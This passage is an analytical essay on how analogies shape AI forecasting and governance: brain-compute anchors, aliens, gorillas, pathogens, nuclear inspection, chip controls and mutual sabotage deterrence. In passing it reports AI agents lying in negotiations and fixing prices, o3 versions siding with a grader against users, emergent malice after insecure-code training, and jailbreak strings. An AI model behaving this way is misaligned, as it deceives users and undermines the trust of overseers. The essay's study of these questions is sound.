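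These forecasts still go wrong, in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. But AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario. Cotra made new predictions in January 2026, and within months she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the ones about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

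These forecasters now rely on measurements of AI systems instead of comparisons with the brain, much as physicists came to rely on Coulomb's measurements of electric charge instead of the analogy with gravity. The forecasters' shift is less complete, because METR can measure only existing systems and they still have to extrapolate to future ones.

### Testing the anchor alone

Even after transformative AI arrives, it will be hard to test Cotra's estimates against the computation that went into it. The estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, so someone would have to convert the figure, and the result would depend on how fast algorithms had improved, the same uncertainty that spoiled the forecast. Suppose developers train the first such system in 2030 with 10²⁸ operations. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year, this equals about 6 × 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms,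 close to the genome anchor. If they have improved only 1.3-fold a year, it equals about 1.4 × 10²⁹, which is closer to the lifetime anchor.

Other tests don't depend on the growth rate. One commenter in Yudkowsky's discussion thought very little evidence supported the assumption about natural and artificial efficiency, and suggested that researchers state in advance which measurements it covers, compare many more pairs of natural and artificial things, and check whether the efficiency gap was also similar across fields in 1950 or 2000. If human devices fall short of nature by a factor of ten in one field and a million in another, there is no reason to expect a factor of ten for brains.

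Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, suggested comparing AI models with animals whose brains are about the same size. By Cotra's measure, GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse's brain. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) also describes a study by an Open Philanthropy intern, Guille Costa, who found that AI systems could apparently match a honeybee's most impressive abilities with about a thousandth of the computation. Taken at face value, this means the anchors are far too high, but a bee does many things that those systems don't. Similarly, GPT-3 could write an essay but couldn't find food or escape from a cat, as a mouse can.

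A fairer version would fix a broad set of an animal's abilities in advance, train AI systems to match all of them, and repeat this for several species. If the ratio of artificial to natural computation stayed roughly constant from bees to mice to monkeys, extending it to humans would be reasonable. If it varied a thousandfold, the human brain would be a poor guide to how much computation AI needs, even if transformative AI arrived in the year someone had forecast from it.

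## AI compared with aliens, new species and pathogens

People who warn about AI also compare it with aliens, with a species more intelligent than ours and with pathogens. These comparisons are vivid but much harder to check than the comparison with the human brain, which gave forecasters a number to argue about.

The alien comparison is about motives. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so we can't assume it follows human principles by default.

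The comparison between AI and a new species is about control. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions. Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* calls this the "gorilla problem" and infers that a machine able to outsmart people could marginalize them in the same way.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has likened AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder and harder to contain once it gets out. If the comparison is right, people have to act before AI is released.

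| Source | Shared with AI | Not shared | Link that carries the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | A mind that did not develop as ours did | Developers train AI on human writing and can read and change its weights | A different origin produces aims we can't predict |
| A more intelligent species | May surpass its predecessors in many abilities | Gorillas did not design, test or select humans | Greater intelligence brings control |
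| Pathogens | Copies can multiply | AI needs suitable computers, and people now do most of the copying | Copies multiply faster than anyone can remove them |

### Checking the links

A guiding analogy normally draws on something familiar, but nobody has met an alien. Any link between an alien's origin and its aims is therefore a guess about aliens as well as about AI. Some defenders consider this an advantage because the comparison reminds people how little they know, whereas comparing future AI with today's chatbots may make them overconfident. However, the word "alien" also brings to mind film invaders with a fixed and hostile purpose, which weakens this defense.

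The gorilla analogy rests on a single real case, and intelligence explains only part of it. *Stuart Russell*, TeamDay's summary of an interview with the computer scientist, says he considers intelligence the most important factor in who controls the planet. Yet an unarmed person alone among gorillas controls very little. Humans gained power through language, tools and cooperation over many generations. AI systems might acquire similar advantages, since many copies can work together, but for now they rely on people. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

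The same source can support a different lesson. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that has threatened the survival of the species that has it, for example through nuclear arsenals. On that reading, an intelligent species is endangered by its own intelligence, whether or not a more intelligent one appears.

The standard measure of a pathogen's spread is R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Starting from 100 cases, the nth round of infection produces 100 × Rⁿ new cases. The tenth round produces 102,400 if R is 2, but about 11 if R is 0.8, in which case the outbreak is dying out. Researchers could try to estimate the equivalent for AI, which would be the number of other computers on which a running copy could install itself before someone shut it down.

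An AI model can be impossible to recall even if it never copies itself. Once a developer posts its weights for download, anyone can keep the file.

### Pathogens, feature by feature

Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, describes three differences between the two risks. First, pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have had eons to evolve defenses. AI could also do harm through computer networks, courts, elections and infrastructure, few of which were designed to withstand it. Second, health systems that spend trillions of dollars a year can turn to fighting a pandemic, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Manheim estimated that the effort to manage AI risk involved no more than a few thousand people and perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Third, laboratories have rules for handling dangerous microbes, and doctors know where to report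 a disease, but Manheim found no equivalent for AI.

The last two differences describe institutions as they were in 2024, which governments can change. These differences weaken the idea that existing biological rules would work for AI, but not the idea that AI could spread too widely to be recalled, because that depends on copying.

One reader similarly objected that two things have no overall degree of analogy, and that a comparison is sound if the point it supports depends on a feature they share. Manheim agreed that careful uses are fine, such as citing COVID-19 to show why exponential growth calls for early action. He still rejected the general claim that AI poses uncontrollable risks "like pathogens do", because people who hear it don't work out for themselves which features AI and pathogens share.

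### Barnett's case against most AI analogies

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Matthew Barnett, 2024) is the broadest criticism. Barnett accepts using analogies to explain an idea, but he objects that people treat them as arguments and that they give the impression of a credible model of AI where none exists. He wants detailed arguments about the AI systems themselves.

Barnett also thinks people choose analogies to fit their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who made the forecast based on the brain, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. Similarly, people who want to show that training produces unintended aims cite human evolution when they could cite what a person learns in one lifetime.

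Neither the golden retriever nor the chimpanzee is an obviously fair comparison for AI. People have domesticated very few species, so the golden retriever is a rare success. Nobody has bred chimpanzees for good behavior over many generations, but developers do select AI systems for it. Choosing between the two analogies requires knowing how closely training resembles breeding, and someone who knew that would hardly need either analogy.

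Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some evidence that analogies take the place of arguments. They used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, and an analogy can supply these premises without anyone noticing.

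One guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, explicitly compared guaranteeing permanent control of a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion machines, but nobody has established a comparable law about controlling software. His argument also relies on the premise that no complex program has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. That premise is worth debating, and people can debate it without the analogy.

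### Replies to Barnett

Manheim answered that Barnett has no real alternative to analogy. The AI systems in question don't exist yet, so nobody can observe them, and Barnett's own "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends rests on unstated intuitions. Manheim called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Another critic noticed that Barnett expects AIs to be "born directly into our society", which makes them sound like children. Barnett replied that he had labeled that passage a picture and not an argument.

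The critics are right that Barnett can't avoid comparisons, but extrapolating from existing systems has one advantage over comparing AI with aliens: events can soon contradict the extrapolation. Barnett's picture can already be checked. He expected AIs to be numerous and to work alongside people, which has happened. He also expected engineering to determine their behavior directly, but Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them.

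Chris Leong, another reader, replied that most people need something concrete, so if only one side gives up analogies, it will lose the public argument. Listeners also already have a picture of AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Comparing AI to a chimpanzee may usefully correct someone who thinks of it as a child that will turn out well if people treat it kindly.

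Leong suggested pairing the analogy you favor with a plausible rival and explaining where AI falls between them. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* applies a similar idea in a shared spreadsheet, where people can add points for and against each comparison. Pairing analogies is a better remedy than banning them, provided that the rival is one an informed opponent would choose. Barnett objected that when Cotra and her interviewer discussed an alternative, they chose Google Maps, which few well-informed optimists would defend as a model of AI.

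### Fifty-five comparisons

Two analogies may still be too few. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas listed 55 in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, grouped by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it or what side effects it has. The list includes aliens, animals, tools and humanity's successor, but not pathogens, so it is incomplete. Making Science Public (2025) reports that dozens of academic papers on AI metaphors have appeared since. With so many available, a speaker can find a comparison to suit almost any conclusion, which supports Barnett's complaint about selection.

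The choice of analogy can have legal consequences. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different implications for whether the weapons are lawful. But Maas also cites a 2011 experiment that suggests an analogy's influence has limits. People who read about crime as a "beast" favored tougher policing. Those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to remedies like those used in public health, but most of them still preferred policing.

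The table compares seven popular analogies on features that matter to governments.

| Comparison | Where it fits AI | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | Its reasoning may be unlike ours | It develops gradually, among people, from human data |
| The brain | Larger systems tend to be more capable | A few companies own most of the hardware |
| The neocortex | It can extend a person's ability to plan | It can increasingly act without the person |
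| Climate change | Countries may leave costly precautions to others | It changes within years, and experts agree less about the danger |
| Electricity | Nearly every industry can use it | Electric current is uniform, well understood and has no goals |
| The Industrial Revolution | Owners and workers may fight over the gains | The change may be much faster and could reduce human control |
| Nuclear fission | States may try to control a few key supplies | Private companies lead its development |

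A government worried about unemployment would learn more from comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution than to aliens, and one planning an international agreement would do better to start with climate change or nuclear fission.

### A species or a tool?

Competing analogies can be tested against each other if they predict different things. Members of a species have preferences that persist across situations, and they act on them without being told to, whereas a tool has no preferences. If a trained language model is more like a species than a tool, it should show persistent preferences even when nobody has asked it to do anything.

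Much of the striking behavior of AI agents doesn't show whether they are more like a new species or a tool. In a business simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, but its instructions were to maximize profits, and a badly specified tool might do the same.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a better test. The three Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a person flips a coin to decide which of two tasks to set. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The text stopped just before the result, in the person's part of the conversation, so the model only had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The preference for the better outcome persisted across 50 versions with different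 tasks and with the sides swapped. Before its later training, the same model typically gave both outcomes about equal chances.

This counts against the simplest tool analogy, as do the later versions of o3 that sided with the grader against users. It only weakly supports the species analogy, because the model may just have learned to favor pleasant text. Marks and colleagues also found that fully trained models given text outside a conversation usually continued it much as models with only pretraining do, with no more sign of goals of their own. That weakens the species analogy, because a gorilla still has preferences when nobody is talking to it.

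Marks and colleagues prefer a third comparison, in which a language model is like an author and the assistant that users talk to is one of its characters, assembled largely from the people and fictional beings in the model's training text. This explains a result that people would not expect if they thought of models as aliens or tools. Models that researchers trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, but they didn't if the training prompts asked for insecure code. Sabotaging code unasked is probably a sign of malice, but someone who does it on request may only be trying to help.

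The alien analogy is better at accounting for mistakes. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make some of them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to the author's limited skill and not to the character. This explanation is plausible, but it could cover almost any strange behavior unless they say in advance which kinds would count against their view. They do name one kind, which is assistant behavior extremely unlike that of any person or fictional character.

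Pachocki doubts that a well-chosen character will survive enough training on very hard goals, because the model can learn to bend its principles to reach those goals. Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen as the amount of training grows, though they had not noticed their explanatory model becoming a worse guide to AI behavior during 2025. None of these observations tests the gorilla problem's link between greater intelligence and control, since an AI can have preferences without the power to impose them.

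### Showing that something is possible

A comparison that makes no distinct prediction can still refute a claim that something never happens. Humans have destroyed much of the gorillas' habitat for farmland and timber, mostly without ill will toward gorillas, so one species can ruin another without hating it. This counters the view, held by some people, that AI could endanger us only if it hated us. Gorillas didn't design humans, but that difference doesn't matter here because the claim is about whether harm requires hatred. Barnett likewise accepts the chimpanzee as an illustration that an AI could seem friendly and turn out not to be.

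The example can't show how likely the outcome is. To estimate that, Barnett wants people to collect every relevant case before looking at how each one ended. This would be difficult for the species analogy because people would first have to agree on which cases are relevant. Their choice would affect the estimate, since gorillas are endangered under human control but dogs number in the hundreds of millions.

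## AI compared with nuclear weapons

Comparisons with gorillas and aliens mostly affect how people talk about AI, but the comparison with nuclear weapons also guides policy. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Researchers have suggested that governments control AI chips as they control uranium, and that rival powers deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. These proposals are based on different parts of nuclear history, so one could be sound even if the others aren't.

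### Forty-three studies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then checked their reference lists for more. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. This is a sensible way to collect lessons, but a work concluding that nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI might well have been excluded, so the number of works can't show how often the comparison helps.

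The works cover four problem areas. One is how people tried to control nuclear technology before anyone had built a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited success at best, and Soviet spies later got past security at the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb. Toby Ord infers that AI developers can't leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind.

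Works on international strategy borrow ideas about arms races and deterrence. One model combines the dynamics of arms races and patent races, and implies that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Works on international institutions mostly discuss the IAEA and arms control treaties. Those on domestic regulation discuss nuclear power plants, whose operators must show in advance that certain risks are below a set level. Several researchers want the same requirement for AI developers.

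Hatz's main finding is that many of the works don't depend on AI and nuclear technology being closely alike, although critics often object that the two are too different for the comparison to be useful. These works use nuclear history as a source of vocabulary for strategic problems, as a record of what went wrong, and as proof that governments have seriously considered radical proposals.

### Can a suggestion mislead?

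Hatz's defense holds for institutions, since a researcher can learn from the IAEA without wanting to copy it. But borrowing the vocabulary of nuclear weapons also brings in assumptions. An article in *Lawfare* argues that the word "race" implies a finish line, which competition in AI doesn't have. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison, in which the damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. Someone picturing a nuclear attack may look for one terrible event and pay less attention to a gradual loss of trust in news and elections.

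The cautionary lessons depend more than they seem to on AI being like nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This inference assumes that governments would resent a permanent disadvantage in AI as they did in nuclear weapons, which seems likely, but it doesn't assume that software is like uranium. The lesson that an AI agency would struggle because software is hard to inspect requires no likeness, but the evidence for it comes from software, and nuclear history only raised the question.

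Radical precedents do little harm if people go on to examine the proposals, since considering a bad idea takes little effort. The danger is that people consider too few alternatives. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points to agreements that restrain behavior without restricting a technology. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit dangerous maneuvers by their ships and to give warning of some of them. Governments could similarly agree to notify each other before starting very large training runs. A policymaker who looked only at nuclear treaties might never think of this.

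An analogy can mislead even when people use it only for suggestions, because it affects which questions they ask. This is a reason to draw suggestions from several fields, as some works in Hatz's review do by adding comparisons with aviation, finance or medicine.

### Inspecting something that can be copied

IAEA inspectors rely partly on bookkeeping, which works because plutonium can't be in two places at once. For example, if a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 900, it should have 400 left. If inspectors find only 390, they have to explain the missing 10 kilograms, which is more than the 8 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

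The IAEA checks accounts of nuclear material to see whether any is missing. Someone who copies a trained AI model's weights leaves the original where it was, so a similar check would find nothing missing. This part of the IAEA's work therefore has no counterpart for software, much as conservation of energy has no counterpart in the theory of utility.

Inspectors also need to tell permitted from forbidden activity. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up a few percent of the uranium in most power reactors and typically about 90 percent in weapons, so a sample can reveal a violation. Klyman and Piliero argue that nothing similar separates peaceful from harmful AI. A model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

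Hatz reports further objections. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, AI changes faster than international bodies usually act, and companies do much of the work on AI. Governments also lack the agreement about AI's dangers that they had about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

The best reply comes from Mauricio Baker, who studied how countries verified nuclear arms agreements. Baker thinks verification could become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods and institutions early. Inspectors could keep track of chips as they do plutonium, because a chip, like a kilogram of plutonium, is in only one place. However, counting chips would tell them only how much computing a data center can do. To enforce a limit on dangerous training, they would also need some way to check how the owners use the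 chips.

An AI agency could still take on other parts of the IAEA's work. The IAEA sets safety standards, supports research and helps countries use nuclear technology, and none of this depends on catching countries that break the rules. The objections to inspection therefore apply only weakly to an agency with these more modest tasks.

### Controlling chips like uranium

Governments might control both nuclear weapons and advanced AI by controlling a scarce physical input. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make, and training a leading AI model takes many advanced chips, which few companies can make. Klyman and Piliero, who reject most of the nuclear comparison, call this its "one fortunate similarity". Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, defend chip controls but note that chips, unlike nuclear material, emit no radiation that could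 reveal them, and that nuclear technology has no real equivalent of releasing a model's weights.

Another difference is that AI chips can be rented. A Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could pay to use them over the internet in a third country. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued a rule that it says is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

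According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a license since November 19 if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s.

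Data centers that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting up the chips. A data center that imports chips for permitted customers may also need a new license if it later rents more than the limit to a Chinese company. Data centers that already did so had 90 days to get one.

Chips are scarce, as the analogy with uranium assumes, but keeping them out of a country doesn't stop people there from using them. A company can train a model on rented chips abroad and then download it as a file. A country can also pay another to enrich its uranium, but it has to take delivery before it can build a bomb, so uranium controls don't need a rule about remote use. For chips, officials have to find out which company is renting them and who owns it, which is closer to how banks look for money laundering than to how governments guard plutonium.

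Other decisions also fit the analogy badly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for license applications to sell H200s and similar chips to China, which the US had previously presumed it would deny. According to the Federal Register, one condition is that shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments to US customers. No government would sell a rival weapons-grade uranium on such terms. The policy makes more sense if officials see chips as valuable commercial goods that also have military uses.

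The scarcity may not last either. The amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that have changed fairly slowly, whereas Scott Alexander estimates that AI algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. Chip controls might still delay the most advanced systems, which need the most computing, but they would be a poor way to keep any particular ability permanently out of reach.

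### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each expected that if it launched a nuclear attack, the other would destroy it in return. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction (MAD). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a version for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. This version is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

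A country that builds a superintelligence and controls it might dominate its rivals, but if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and perhaps eventually with missiles. If each country expects this, none should try to build superintelligence alone. TIME's op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicted that this form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would become the "default regime" as governments came to understand the situation.

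*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) lists seven conditions that made MAD work and argues that MAIM doesn't clearly meet any of them. The table sets these objections beside the replies in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025).

| Condition for MAD | Objection to MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI improves gradually, with no single step like a missile launch | AI systems designing their successors without human help would cross a line |
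| Visible attacks | Countries may hide projects or misjudge what they can do | The largest data centers are hard to bury, and most laboratories have weak security |
| A known attacker | AI could disguise who is responsible | Sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it |
| Weapons that survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether they would | Sabotage comes before an attack, so it doesn't need to survive one |
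| Retaliation that succeeds | Owners can rebuild data centers or move the work | Guarding against sabotage slows a project even if no attack comes |
| Weapons that stay under control | An AI system may escape control | This gives even allies a reason to object |
| Shared understanding | Few governments think in these terms yet | Security analysts already see the stakes, and talks can clarify them |

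Hendrycks and Khoja say that they compared MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD) only as a teaching aid. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, they aim to stop a project before it is finished, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. Hendrycks and Khoja think critics have wrongly judged MAIM by the standards of MAD. If so, borrowed vocabulary misled the critics, although MAIM's name encouraged the mistake by echoing MAD.

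The reply deals well with the conditions that concern retaliation. But preemption depends more on early detection than retaliation does, because a country can retaliate after an attack but has to preempt a rival before the rival finishes building.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives several reasons governments might not see a dangerous project in time. Chips and data centers are only rough signs of progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts or be spread over many laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival can also look like spying to steal its work.

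False alarms could start a conflict. Suppose that 10 of 200 large AI projects are dangerous, and that intelligence agencies identify 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. They would flag 9 dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones, so if every flagged project were attacked, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit the wrong target. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever dangerous projects are rare. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that races to build superintelligence would create such risks with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed warnings would reduce them. That is a fair point if rivals accept inspections.

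*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, finds the reasoning about inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to allow inspections, but a country can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to begin with ordinary spying and move to inspections later. This avoids the circularity only if ordinary spying already works well enough to make the threat believable.

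MIRI also doubts that sabotage can stop a project. The computer worm Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed their progress. A delay might not deter a government that expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

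Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. Threats might steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on defenses. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until countries could agree on better verification. But defenses could also make the situation worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

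The main uncertainty is how much time rivals would have to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that AI systems would need months or years to design a superintelligence, while one critic thinks days or weeks are possible. We can't use nuclear history to determine which estimate is right. In two years, a government could probably investigate, warn the other side and act, but in two weeks it might not even confirm what is happening.

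### A weapon or a general-purpose technology?

Klyman and Piliero object more broadly that AI is useful almost everywhere and comes mainly from companies. By their figures, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. The first atomic bombs, by contrast, came from a secret government program and had one use. Electricity or industrialization therefore seems a better comparison. Governments that reason from electricity will tend to worry about access, safety standards, training and monopolies, and will see secrecy and strict controls as obstacles.

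Defenders of the nuclear comparison reply that the relevant features are catastrophic stakes and rivalry between great powers. Electricity can kill people and start fires, but a single electrical accident can't threaten a whole country. If an AI system could, the everyday uses of similar systems, such as writing emails, would do little to reduce the danger.

The industrial comparison still leaves room for rivalry between countries. In the nineteenth century, countries that industrialized early used their factories, railroads and steamships to dominate others. Their dominance took decades to build and didn't depend on any one superweapon. This history suggests that a country could gain great power from AI through its whole economy, in which case its rivals would have no single project to sabotage.

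Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, keeps both comparisons and adds a third, with earlier advances in computing. On this view, AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst possible consequences, the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and the internet in how it spreads. Makrehchi also proposes five tests of whether AI still behaves like an ordinary technology:

- Can people predict its progress from simple trends?
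- Do AI systems greatly improve their own training without human oversight?
- Do audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm?
- Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
- Can workers, schools and laws adapt within years?

The tests are useful because they are about AI itself rather than uranium or steam engines. But most of them lack thresholds, so two people with the same evidence could disagree about the result.

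In 2026, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, were still using both kinds of comparison. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. During the Cold War, the superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that the missiles could survive a surprise attack and each side would feel less pressure to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against a rival's AI, so that it doesn't have to win an AI race or stop one.

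Protecting AI projects from sabotage is close to the opposite of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), under which countries would leave them vulnerable. The Cold War offers a precedent for both approaches, because nuclear deterrence required missiles that could survive an attack and cities that couldn't. By this analogy, countries should protect data centers if they correspond to missiles and leave them exposed if they correspond to cities, but the analogy doesn't determine which they correspond to.

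A separate 2026 paper from RAND treats AI more as an economic technology and argues that firms and countries that can withstand AI accidents may overtake those that reached advanced AI first. Researchers who started from nuclear strategy and researchers who started from economic competition both recommended resilience. A government that accepts either analysis has a reason to invest in resilience without first deciding whether AI is more like a nuclear weapon or a power grid.

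### When the test is a policy's success

A policy based on an analogy is harder to judge than a forecast, which fails if the predicted event doesn't happen by the stated date. If no country has built superintelligence by 2035, MAIM may have deterred them all, or nobody may have known how to build it. Even MAD has this problem, because the superpowers never fought a nuclear war, but nobody can rerun the Cold War without the threat of retaliation to see whether that threat prevented one.

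People may also disagree about what success means. An official who wants to preserve the American lead will consider chip controls a success if Chinese companies fall further behind. Someone who wants all countries to develop AI more slowly may call the same result a failure if American companies speed up.

It is therefore better to test the particular similarity between AI and nuclear weapons that each policy depends on. To test inspection, two governments could run a trial in which one hides a forbidden training run among ordinary work and the other tries to find it. If the inspectors did no better than guessing, the nuclear comparison would no longer be a useful guide to inspection, even if nobody had yet broken a treaty.

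Chip controls should be judged by how much computing the restricted companies can use, not by how many chips cross the border. If a company can't import 10,000 chips but rents the equivalent of 9,000 abroad, the controls have reduced its computing by only 10 percent. Deterrence assumes that governments can see what their rivals are doing. Intelligence agencies could test this by recording their estimates of rivals' unreleased models and comparing them with what the rivals release later. The surprise over DeepSeek counts against the assumption, but it is one case, and a full record would show how often governments miss something important.

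These tests would need repeating, because a policy can weaken the link it depends on. For example, threats against large data centers give countries a reason to build hidden or scattered ones, which are harder to monitor. Restrictions on chip exports gave companies a reason to rent chips instead of buying them.

When officials close a loophole in chip controls, the source of the remedy is a better test of the nuclear comparison than the loophole itself, since governments close loopholes in every kind of law. If officials keep finding remedies in nuclear controls that work for chips, the comparison is still useful. The United States has expanded its chip controls repeatedly since October 2022, and its remedy for chip rental was to look at who the customers are, which has little to do with how governments guard uranium. If later remedies also come from elsewhere, officials could reasonably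 keep the chip controls and stop thinking of chips as uranium.
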